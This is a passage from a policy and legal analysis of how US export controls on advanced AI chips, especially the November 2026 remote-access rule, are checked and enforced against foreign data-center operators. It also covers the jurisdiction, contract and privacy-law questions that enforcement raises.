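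Broader estimates must also make assumptions about undetected schemes. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tavenner cites a higher estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Using the rough conversion above, the servers in the Super Micro case could account for 10 to 20 percent of that total if all of them went to China.

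The high end of the 2024 range is more than ten times the low end, so the range is too wide to show whether a new control has cut smuggling even by half. These figures exclude chips that stayed in a Malaysian data center while a Chinese company rented them.

### How BIS checks end users

BIS's main tool for testing what foreign buyers say is the end-use check, in which an official visits the buyer and looks for the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes five steps:

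1. A specialist in the United States picks a shipment, using shipping records, license files and intelligence.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or company, and officials arrange the visit.
3. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy, inspects the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the results and recommends a rating, which a supervisor reviews.
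5. If the rating is bad, the specialist starts the follow-up.

A favorable rating means the buyer is using the goods as the rules require. An unfavorable one means the officer found signs of a violation, such as diversion. If the officer can't complete the check, for example because the company won't cooperate or can't be found at its address, the rating is "unverified".

BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS does not appear to have said how many were at data centers. Export control officers did about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With that number, each would have averaged about 135 checks in the year, or more than two a week.

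The staff has grown since. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials overseas and 299 enforcement positions in all. He asked for 65 and 669, and called existing resources "spread too thin" (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives an average workload of 26 cases and 19 further leads per agent. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though that may no longer be true.

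The Inspector General's audit looked mainly at 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 38 of them unfavorable and 94 unverified, a combined rate of nearly 20 percent. BIS argues that this rate shows its checks work. It suggests that specialists were choosing suspicious buyers, but it doesn't measure how many others they missed.

The auditors found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, each using their own method. Of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 lacked supporting documents in the case system. Specialists never put 15 of the 94 unverified companies on an internal watch list, and took up to 706 days to add others. These checks predate the recent hiring and concern a different country, but the same office chooses which chip buyers to visit.

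The Inspector General also says that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items. BIS fairly objects that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The share of high-risk shipments it checks would be a better figure, but BIS rejected a recommendation to work out how many of those it should check.

To check compliance with the remote access rule, the officer would also have to see tenant and billing records and compare them with outside evidence. This would take longer than inspecting the hardware, even where the host country allows American officials into the building. BIS also gives notice before a visit, which an operator can use to set up dummy servers or clean up its customer list.

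### Malaysia's planned disclosures

A host government has an advantage over BIS because it can collect information from every operator in the country. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA.

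The duty will cover only GPUs under American export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Johari has not said whether operators must give chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials will inspect the sites. The authorities would need the models to calculate TPP and the serial numbers to tell whether two operators had declared the same chips.

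Malaysia has little to start from because it requires no license to import AI chips, although it has required a permit to export American ones since July 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that in early December, Johari told parliament that "we do not even know who is importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of buyers. If Malaysia fills its register from that list, the register will not be independent evidence of what American sellers shipped. Malaysia would do better to collect import declarations from operators first and then compare them with the list.

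With both sets of figures, Malaysia could apply the reconciliation to the whole country. Imports should equal the chips in data centers and warehouses, plus returns, scrap and exports with a permit. A large remainder would suggest smuggling. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports Johari as saying that investigators will look for re-exported GPUs in shipping manifests and customs declarations. But a smuggler who ships servers in unmarked boxes is unlikely to declare them as GPUs.

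The disclosures Johari has announced are less likely to reveal restricted tenants. Malaysian rules have not required data centers to identify their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The trade ministry says it is now collecting customer information, but an analyst at MBSB Research told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

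Renting to Chinese companies may not break Malaysian law. Asked about Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Johari said he "cannot see what law" the government could use to investigate such a company if it buys GPUs for its own data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

### Paying people to report violations

Employees often know things that meters and manifests can't show, such as that a Singapore tenant is controlled from Shenzhen. Singapore's case against three men accused of lying to server suppliers about the end users began with an anonymous tip, according to PC Gamer's *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China*.

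The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay for such information. As NTD describes the bill, BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports and keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. Employers could not fire or otherwise punish whistleblowers. A person whose original information led to a fine would get 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. In 2025, BIS fined the software company Cadence Design Systems $95 million. The award on a fine that size would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million.

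The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and held it without sending it to a committee, the last action recorded in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). A House committee had already approved a companion bill in April.

Rewards on this scale would probably attract good evidence, including from engineers and accountants outside the United States. But a whistleblower gets a share only of what the government collects, and a shell company in Singapore may have no money left. An American ban on retaliation may be little help to an employee in Johor. The government would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would be difficult unless Congress also funds more agents, since each already has 26 cases.

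### From a discrepancy to a penalty

BIS should respond to most discrepancies by first asking for more information. If the operator near Kuala Lumpur is 1,000 chips short, BIS can ask the seller for serial numbers and delivery records, ask the operator for an explanation, and arrange an end-use check. The operator might produce a return receipt that explains the shortfall within a day.

If the check comes back unverified, the specialist is supposed to put the company on the internal watch list, which leads to closer screening of license applications, and may nominate it for the public Unverified List. This requires only that BIS failed to confirm that the company is genuine, not that it proved a violation. An unfavorable rating should also start an investigation.

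Investigations can end in a warning letter, a civil fine or a prosecution. In fiscal year 2025, BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases, with about $108 million in civil penalties. Its investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions. The largest recent penalty was $252 million, against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. The most serious charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison.

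According to the Inspector General, BIS generally takes four or five years to investigate and close a case. An H100 could do most of its useful work in that time. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 Russia and Belarus cases it opened during the period the auditors examined.

BIS can restrict a company's supplies sooner by adding it to the Entity List, after which suppliers need a license to send it controlled American goods. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Malaysia then promised to tell data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. For a company that rents data center space, losing that space could be worse than losing its next delivery of chips.

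A supplier can act even faster, since it doesn't need a court's permission to stop selling. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed more than a year before the blacklisting. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues diverted servers have a short useful life because they get no official support or software updates. But the servers keep running without either, and a buyer with capable engineers may be able to maintain them for years.

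## Authority over foreign operators, by regulation and by contract

Fines and blacklists deter an operator only if American authorities can enforce them, and it is far from obvious that they can do so against a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur that has never done business in the United States. BIS claims authority over the company's H100s rather than over the company in general, and the remote access rule applies to the operator because it has those chips. Suppliers can add duties by contract, and those duties don't depend on how far American law extends.

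### How a chip abroad stays under American law

American goods remain under the EAR wherever they go, but TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 in Taiwan. BIS covers such chips through its foreign direct product rule. Under the version for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip that meets the technical criteria is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product.

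Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Without that scope, BIS would have a much weaker claim over a chip that went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. The chip stays under the EAR even when it is built into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review.

*De minimis* relief is also unavailable when a seller has reason to know that the buyer will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. This relief usually exempts a foreign-made product from the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, though the limit is lower for some destinations and products. For example, a Korean company might sell a prefabricated data hall for $10 million, including $2 million of covered American chips. The chips make up 20 percent of the value, so the data hall would normally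 be exempt, but the company couldn't claim the exemption if it had reason to know of the buyer's plans.

BIS treats a change of use after delivery as an in-country transfer. On that basis, it requires the operator in Kuala Lumpur to get a license when it takes on the wrong tenant.

### Whether Congress gave BIS this power

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers "items", meaning goods, software and technology. In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR. According to Timewell, a Japanese company, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS took a similar view of software. According to the law firm Wiley, a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without "exporting" it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

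Many people saw this as a gap in the law. The Remote Access Security Act would fill it by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Timewell points out that the bill would leave the definition of "export" unchanged and create a separate category for remote access. That could matter for chips in the United States, which the remote access rule doesn't cover because nobody has exported them. The House has passed the bill twice, but it stalled in the Senate both times.

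WilmerHale observes that BIS backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. In November 2026, BIS went ahead without one, calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the preamble.

BIS has a stronger argument for authority over foreign operators than its history suggests. In ECRA, Congress directed the President to control in-country transfers of items by foreigners as well as Americans. It defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. An operator that switches 800 H100s from work for a local bank to training a model for a Beijing company has changed their end use in the ordinary sense of the term. Congress also authorized restrictions on particular end uses, and BIS has long controlled otherwise ordinary goods when they are intended for missiles or nuclear weapons. On this view,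 BIS is regulating what the operator does with a controlled machine, even if the operator sells the result as a service.

The argument against BIS also starts from the text of ECRA. Congress gave the President power over some activities as well as items, but only the activities of Americans, and only in connection with listed subjects such as nuclear weapons, missiles and certain foreign military or intelligence services. A Malaysian company renting out computing power for a retailer's language model falls outside both limits. If BIS can control any service by calling it the end use of a machine, those limits mean very little. An operator could also argue that it remains the end user throughout and that its end use is always running a cloud service, which fits BIS's old advice.

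BIS's support for the failed bill is weak evidence of what ECRA means, though it would be useful in a legal brief. Agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have, and a bill can stall for reasons unrelated to its legal merits.

The strength of BIS's position depends on what the operator is doing:

- **New shipments.** BIS is on firm ground. Congress plainly allowed it to require a license for an export because of what the recipient will do with the goods.
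- **A new tenant on existing chips.** The definition of an in-country transfer favors BIS, but a court would have to accept that a change of tenant changes the end use or end user.
- **Tenants who were there before the rule.** An operator that served the same Chinese tenant on 18 and 20 November 2026 changed nothing, so it is hard to identify an export, reexport or transfer that needs a license.

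This may explain why WilmerHale could not find the prohibition behind the 90-day deadline for existing services. BIS's stated sanction for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which BIS can impose by refusing licenses for new chips, so it might not need to prove that continuing the old service was illegal.

### Who could challenge the rule

No company appears to have sued over the rule by early December 2026. Most public criticism has come from law firms writing to clients.

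A company would have difficulty challenging a BIS rule in court. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets companies ask a court to strike down a federal rule that exceeds the agency's authority or lacks a reasonable explanation, but in ECRA, Congress exempted most of BIS's work from that kind of review. A company can still claim that BIS acted wholly outside its powers or violated the Constitution, though a foreign operator with no presence in the United States may have few constitutional rights to invoke.

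Courts rarely accept the second kind of claim. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that BIS had no power to put it on the Entity List over forced labor. A federal appeals court treated ordinary judicial review as unavailable and found that the company was unlikely to succeed on its claim that BIS had exceeded its powers. In 2025, the Supreme Court said such claims are available only when an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. ECRA does not specifically forbid BIS from regulating remote access.

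A company would have a better chance as a defendant. An operator charged with violating the rule could argue that ECRA doesn't cover rentals, and since 2024 federal judges have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. The government would also have to prove that the operator acted willfully, which is hard when reputable law firms doubt that the rule is valid. But few operators would risk prosecution to test the law.

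Companies can also submit comments until 19 January 2027. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public on its rules, so a company probably couldn't get this one overturned by arguing that BIS ignored its comments. An operator that describes in detail how the rule would hurt its business may also reveal who its Chinese tenants are. BIS accepts confidential comments, but the sender must justify the secrecy and supply a public version. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies could raise concerns through trade associations, which would let them stay anonymous.

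### Rentals before November 2026

Whether § 744.23 already covered some rentals, as BIS claims, is a separate question from whether ECRA allows BIS to control them. A company can violate a rule only if the rule was in force and covered what the company did.

BIS relies on the phrase "for an entity". Holland & Knight quotes the agency's view that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments to a restricted company itself. This reading is persuasive in some cases. If a Beijing company pays for 1,000 H100s, has them delivered to a contractor in Johor and is the only one to use them, most people would say the contractor got them "for" the Beijing company. It is much less natural to say that a site's operator got its chips "for" a tenant with 51 percent of the computing power. The 50 percent test comes from the 2026 preamble, and nobody could have inferred it from the 2023 rule.

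It is also unclear which section applied after the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into § 742.6. BIS didn't enforce the rule's new requirements, but after a review by Congress's auditors, Pillsbury, another law firm, concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. For an H100 shipped in early 2026, BIS would therefore have to show that the relocated requirement was as broad as BIS says § 744.23 was. Crowell & Moring describes the relocated requirement as covering chips "destined for" restricted companies, which sounds narrower than covering chips supplied on their behalf.

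American courts generally won't uphold a penalty if the agency's rules gave no fair warning that the conduct was illegal. An operator could argue that it had no such warning, citing the 2009 advice and BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS would reply that its advice concerned computing services, whereas § 744.23 concerns chip shipments. That distinction is fair, but it gives BIS a stronger case against the supplier that shipped the chips than against the operator that rented them out. The general federal time limit for civil penalties is five years, so BIS could pursue a December 2023 shipment until December 2028.

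BIS's reading could also affect chips that are already running. General Prohibition Ten, a long-standing provision of the EAR, forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item they know was illegally exported or transferred. If a 2024 shipment to Johor was illegal, an operator that knows this may be breaking the law by running the chips, and Nvidia may be breaking it by repairing them. In May 2026, BIS assured bona fide operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips, but as Crowell & Moring summarizes it, the assurance covered activities "consistent with the EAR". BIS later announced that some rentals had never met that condition, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the assurance without asking BIS.

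### The Soviet pipeline and the Sensor judgment

Foreign governments have objected to this kind of jurisdiction for decades. The best-known dispute concerned a pipeline the Soviet Union was building in the early 1980s to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe.

In December 1981, after the Polish government declared martial law, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies kept working on a Soviet gas pipeline, so in June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American technology licenses. Many of these companies had already signed contracts.

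The European Community protested that the measures violated international law and that goods and technology have no nationality. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies from complying with the American restrictions. The United States responded by denying American goods and technology to companies that made deliveries. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982.

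Meanwhile, the District Court in The Hague had to decide whether the restrictions excused Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, from a contract. Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, a French company, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the restrictions, and the French company sued.

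The court first decided that Dutch law governed the contract. It accepted that a Dutch judge may sometimes give priority to another country's mandatory rules, but not if those rules exceed what international law allows. It then considered the possible grounds for American jurisdiction:

- **Nationality.** A state can regulate its own nationals abroad. Sensor had an American parent, but it was a company formed under Dutch law, and a treaty between the two countries treated it as Dutch.
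- **Protection.** A state can act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. The court didn't think this covered a measure meant to put pressure on Soviet foreign policy.
- **Effects.** A state can sometimes regulate conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. The court couldn't see how a non-American company's delivery of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have such effects.

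On 17 September 1982, the court ordered Sensor to deliver.

A Dutch-owned operator near Amsterdam might rent 900 H100s to a company with a parent in Beijing, under a contract governed by Dutch law. If BIS refused a license and the operator cut the tenant off, the tenant could sue for the rest of its contract. It would cite *Sensor* to argue that the United States has no jurisdiction based on nationality, since this operator doesn't have an American parent. The United States would have a better argument than it did in *Sensor* for jurisdiction based on protecting its security, because BIS justifies the rule by the risk that AI models will help with weapons and cyber-espionage. It would also argue that the H100s, unlike the geophones, depend on American technology. The Hague court didn't have to decide whether that is enough for jurisdiction, and the European Community's position in 1982 was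 that it is not.

Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a court may give effect to another country's mandatory rules if the contract has to be performed in that country and the rules make performance illegal. The contract here would be performed in the Netherlands, so American law doesn't qualify. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that judges may take other countries' rules into account as facts. A Dutch judge could therefore consider the operator's risk of losing its chip supply without accepting that BIS had the right to threaten that loss. The result would depend heavily on the contract.

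### Host governments and consent to inspections

Host governments have reacted much more quietly to the 2026 rule than European governments did in 1982. None appears to have ordered its operators to ignore it, although they have had only a few weeks to respond. Malaysia has asked for clarification and promised to help keep blacklisted companies out of its data centers. It also plans to make operators disclose their GPU imports and power use, but its trade minister announced that plan the week before the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

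Malaysia has good reason to cooperate even if it dislikes the principle. When BIS reviews license applications for the five newly controlled countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. BIS also says it may downgrade the status of countries that tolerate evasion. In 1982, European governments could order companies to deliver compressors that were already in European factories, but Malaysia can't order Nvidia to deliver chips.

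Cooperation matters most for inspections. A state can pass laws that apply abroad, but its officials cannot search a building in another country without that country's consent. A BIS officer who wants to see an operator's servers in Johor therefore needs permission from both Malaysia and the operator. If the operator rents its space, it may also need the building owner's permission to let the officer in.

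An operator can agree to inspections in advance, in its purchase contract or as a condition of a license. It then has no grounds to refuse them, but the agreement doesn't bind the host government, such as Malaysia's. BIS has responded to uncooperative governments by pressuring the companies they host. Under an October 2022 policy, it can start moving a company onto the Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and onto the Entity List after another 60. This is hard on a company that wants to cooperate but whose government won't let it, though it gives the company a reason to lobby.

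### Passing duties down the chain

A contract binds a foreign operator because the operator agreed to its terms, regardless of how a court rules on BIS's jurisdiction. The notice that a supplier must send under § 744.24(e) is weaker because it describes the operator's duties under the EAR, but the operator promises nothing by receiving it. A cautious supplier would put the same text in the purchase contract and have the operator sign it.

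A thorough contract might contain these clauses:

| Clause | What the operator agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell the supplier before restricted companies' access reaches a set level | A dishonest operator stays silent |
| End-use certification | State who will use the chips and for what, and update the statement every year | It is only as good as the operator's own checks |
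| Audit | Show tenant lists, bills and scheduler records to an agreed auditor | The operator may have promised its tenants secrecy |
| Telemetry | Keep the vendor's software installed and reporting | It doesn't identify tenants' owners or clients |
| Duties for resellers and tenants | Put equivalent terms in every contract further down | The supplier may be unable to enforce them itself |
| Suspension | Cut off a tenant that breaks the terms or won't answer questions | Only the operator can press the button |
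| Termination | Let the supplier cancel undelivered orders | It doesn't bring back delivered chips |

The level that triggers a notice should be below the legal threshold, because a supplier that learns of a breach afterward can do little except stop selling. If the notice level were 10 million TPP, an operator with only H100s would have to notify its supplier when restricted companies reached 632 chips, leaving room for another 125 before the license requirement applied at the 758th.

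These duties become harder to enforce with each step down the chain. For example, Nvidia might sell H100s to an operator in Kuala Lumpur, which rents them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to a developer, and the developer trains a model for a client in Beijing. Nvidia is a party only to the first of these four contracts. If the developer conceals its client, it breaks its promise to the reseller. The reseller can sue the developer, and the operator can probably hold the reseller responsible, but Nvidia can normally claim only against the operator. It has no claim against the Beijing client, which never promised Nvidia anything and may not know whose chips it used.

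Even a successful claim might bring Nvidia very little. Courts usually award damages to compensate for a loss, and Nvidia may have lost nothing because it was paid in full for the chips. A right to cancel orders or to make the operator suspend the tenant is worth more to a supplier than a right to sue.

Lawyers can shorten the chain of contracts somewhat by giving Nvidia direct rights against the developer. Since 1999, English law has let a contract give enforceable rights to a named third party, so the developer's contract with the reseller could let Nvidia enforce the ban on restricted clients. The developer could also sign a separate undertaking with Nvidia. And a tenant that installs a chip maker's software usually accepts a license from the chip maker, which can include export terms. None of these creates a claim against a client that only receives a finished model unless the client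 also signs an agreement, which a client that wants to stay hidden won't do.

### When the operator has to break a promise

An operator that finds a hidden Beijing client may face a choice like Sensor's. It would lose about $14 million a year in revenue by cutting off a tenant with 800 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, and the tenant might also claim damages. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to assess possible service interruptions and lost revenue now.

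A contract clause written for this situation can protect the operator. In *Lamesa Investments v Cynergy Bank* (2020), an English bank stopped paying interest on a £30 million loan because its lender's owner was under American sanctions. The loan agreement excused late payment if the delay was needed to comply with "any mandatory provision of law". England's Court of Appeal held that this covered the American sanctions, even though they did not directly forbid the English bank to pay, so the bank could delay payment without defaulting.

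The operator near Amsterdam would do better still with a clause that names American export controls. If the contract refers only to "applicable law", the tenant can argue, as in *Sensor*, that American law doesn't apply. The clause should also let the operator suspend service when it reasonably suspects a violation, since proof may take months, and should say whether the tenant gets a refund.

Local law can also forbid the operator to do what it promised its supplier. For example, the operator may have agreed to hand over tenant records that a privacy law protects, or to refuse a customer that a blocking law requires it to serve. A local court won't order the operator to break local law to fulfill a contract. A foreign judgment or arbitration award may also be impossible to enforce locally if it conflicts with local public policy. The supplier can still stop selling to the operator, because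 that doesn't require a court in the operator's country.

### Cutting off supply

The rule's most credible threat to a foreign operator is therefore the loss of future chip supplies. A vendor can refuse new orders on its own and, with a good termination clause, cancel existing ones. An Entity List entry by BIS affects every supplier of controlled American goods. A denial order goes further and can ban a company from participating in transactions involving anything subject to the EAR. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days, and renew it, without first completing a full case.

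These measures can work quickly. In April 2018, BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, because ZTE had lied about disciplining staff over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE said its main operations had stopped. It soon agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS did not need access to ZTE's factories or a ruling from a Chinese court to get these terms, and it lifted the ban that July.

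ZTE was unusually vulnerable because every phone and network switch it built needed new parts. An operator's exposure depends on whether it plans to expand, and one that has finished building has much less to lose. An operator that wants to add 5,000 H100s, which would earn up to $87.6 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, would be foolish to risk that purchase for a tenant that pays $14 million.

Support and software give suppliers some leverage over chips they have already delivered. General Prohibition Ten generally bars a vendor from servicing a server it knows was transferred illegally, unless BIS gives permission. The operator then loses repairs, security fixes and updates, and may lose other tenants who depend on them. But the chips keep working. If they fail at the 0.45 percent a year that an American supercomputing center experienced, about 98 percent would still be running after four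 years. Even at ten times that rate, 83 percent would be. Nvidia also says its chips have no kill switch that would let it turn them off.

An operator can also look for other suppliers, and a cutoff hurts it less as those alternatives improve. AMD's accelerators are under the same American controls, but smugglers and secondhand dealers may still sell Nvidia chips at a higher price, and Huawei sells its own chips.

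BIS also has to be careful about when it cuts off an operator's supplies. An operator that hopes to buy more chips has a reason to answer questions, admit inspectors and turn away restricted tenants. After a permanent cutoff, it has little reason to do any of these, and serving Chinese customers may be the best use of the chips it already has. BIS could keep some influence by setting out what the operator must do to get its supplies back, as it did with ZTE.

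## Legal limits on collecting and sharing the data

An operator can agree to give its supplier tenant lists, billing records and telemetry, but privacy, secrecy or blocking laws may forbid it to share some of them. Recording how its own chips are used is rarely a legal problem. Whether it may share those records depends on what they contain and on whether the recipient is a vendor, its own government or the US government.

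| Data | Examples | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer content | Code, training data, model weights, prompts | Communications law, trade-secret law and contracts |
| Customer records | Company name, owners, bills, chips reserved | Confidentiality clauses and, in the United States, communications law |
| Personal data | A freelance developer's name, a director's home address | Privacy law |
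| Machine data | Serial numbers, temperatures, firmware versions, power draw | Mostly contracts |

The categories overlap. A record of the hours a chip ran is machine data, but it becomes a customer record when the operator adds an account name. If the customer is an individual, the record is also personal data.

Machine data can also reveal trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the MIT workload experiments, GPU readings could often be used to identify which of 26 kinds of neural network was training. A tenant could reasonably object if its operator sent such readings to a chip maker that also develops AI models. An operator that sends them should at least have the vendor promise to keep them confidential and use them only for agreed purposes.

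Operators need usage records to bill customers and repair servers, so most laws let them collect these records if they tell customers. Reading a customer's code or prompts is much harder to justify, and an operator doesn't need to do it to count chips.

### What BIS can demand in the United States

ECRA authorizes the Commerce Department to require and inspect the records of anyone subject to the Act. BIS can issue subpoenas, and a federal court can order the recipient to comply. Companies abroad must also keep the records the EAR requires and produce them when BIS asks.

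A subpoena has little force against an operator in Johor with no American office or assets, but a supplier in California will normally obey one. Suppliers have to obtain and keep information about a data center's customer checks, so anything an operator tells its supplier could reach BIS.

ECRA also requires BIS to withhold from the public any information it gets through license applications, required reports and investigations, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This should prevent a competitor from getting a tenant list through a freedom-of-information request, but it still lets BIS share the list with prosecutors, other agencies that enforce export controls, and Congress. The protection would therefore be incomplete for a foreign government worried about American intelligence agencies.

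The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications and cloud companies that serve the public can disclose. It covers "remote computing services", which provide storage or processing over a network, so it very probably covers GPU rental. The Act doesn't stop a cloud company from giving a customer's records to a private company such as Nvidia without the customer's consent, but it generally bars the cloud company from volunteering them to an American government agency. Customer content has stronger protection, and disclosing it usually requires the customer's consent or a warrant.

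An agency can subpoena a cloud company for a customer's name, address, length and type of service, session times and means of payment. For other records, such as a file on who owns the customer, it needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a special court order. To get the order, the agency must show specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. BIS also brings many civil cases, where it would have trouble getting the ownership file.

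These limits also matter for routine reports. Suppose an American cloud company wants to tell BIS how many H100s a restricted tenant uses at its Dublin site. The Act has no general exception for regulatory reports, so the safest approach is to put the tenant's consent in the rental contract. BIS can more easily get the chip supplier's copy of the same information, because the Act restricts the cloud company but not the supplier, which isn't providing a cloud service to that tenant.

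American courts have generally been reluctant to apply the Act's privacy restrictions to services provided entirely abroad, so a Malaysian company running its own data center in Johor probably doesn't have to follow them.

### Records that American companies hold abroad

In 2013, US prosecutors got a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that US warrants did not apply to data on foreign servers, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. Congress settled it in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data within its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored.

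The CLOUD Act gives BIS access to data held abroad only when the provider is subject to American jurisdiction and investigators have the subpoena, order or warrant that the Stored Communications Act requires. An American cloud company will usually have to produce records from its Malaysian subsidiary if it controls them, but an independent Malaysian operator that only buys American chips generally won't have to produce its own.

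The Act also allows agreements that let American and foreign investigators request data directly from providers in each other's countries. Britain and Australia have such agreements. A provider can ask an American court to cancel a demand for the content of a foreign customer's communications if compliance would break the law of a country with a suitable agreement. In other cases, the provider has to argue more generally that the court should respect foreign law, and American courts often order production anyway after weighing the two governments' interests.

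### Constitutional limits on compelled records

The US Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts ordinarily allow an agency to subpoena business records if the records are relevant, the demand is specific and compliance isn't too burdensome. The customer usually has little basis to object, because in *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected privacy interest in records held by the bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court made an exception for long-term records of where a person's phone had been, but a company's GPU bills look much more like bank records than like location records.

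The operator has rights in its own files, though. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before being punished for refusing it. A law that let BIS agents demand any American cloud company's tenant list on the spot would have the same problem.

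Regular bulk reports are harder to judge. In 2019, a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over information about their hosts every month, finding that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment. But in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. A report limited to restricted companies above a set number of chips is more like the bank reports, and would be harder to challenge than a monthly list of every tenant.

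Foreign operators probably can't rely on these cases for records kept abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents.

### When European law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about living people. It generally does not cover a tenant company's name, parent or chip count, but it does cover the name of an individual owner.

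Article 6 requires a lawful basis for each use or disclosure of personal data, such as consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest. The legal obligation must come from EU or national law, so an operator can't use it to justify a disclosure that only the EAR require. The operator may have a legitimate interest in keeping its chip supplier, but it must show that the disclosure is necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh its own. European privacy regulators have been skeptical of this argument when the recipient is a foreign authority.

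A separate chapter of the GDPR also requires a safeguard for sending personal data outside the EU. A supplier can sign standard contract terms approved by the European Commission or join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers transfers to participating American companies. Neither arrangement gives an operator general permission to send data to BIS.

Article 48 of the GDPR applies when a foreign court or agency orders disclosure. EU countries will recognize or enforce the order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The operator may still transfer the data on other grounds in the GDPR, but it also needs a lawful basis under Article 6. In a criminal case, BIS could avoid much of this difficulty by asking the host government for help under a treaty. The operator would then answer to its own government, which can usually impose a legal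 obligation to disclose.

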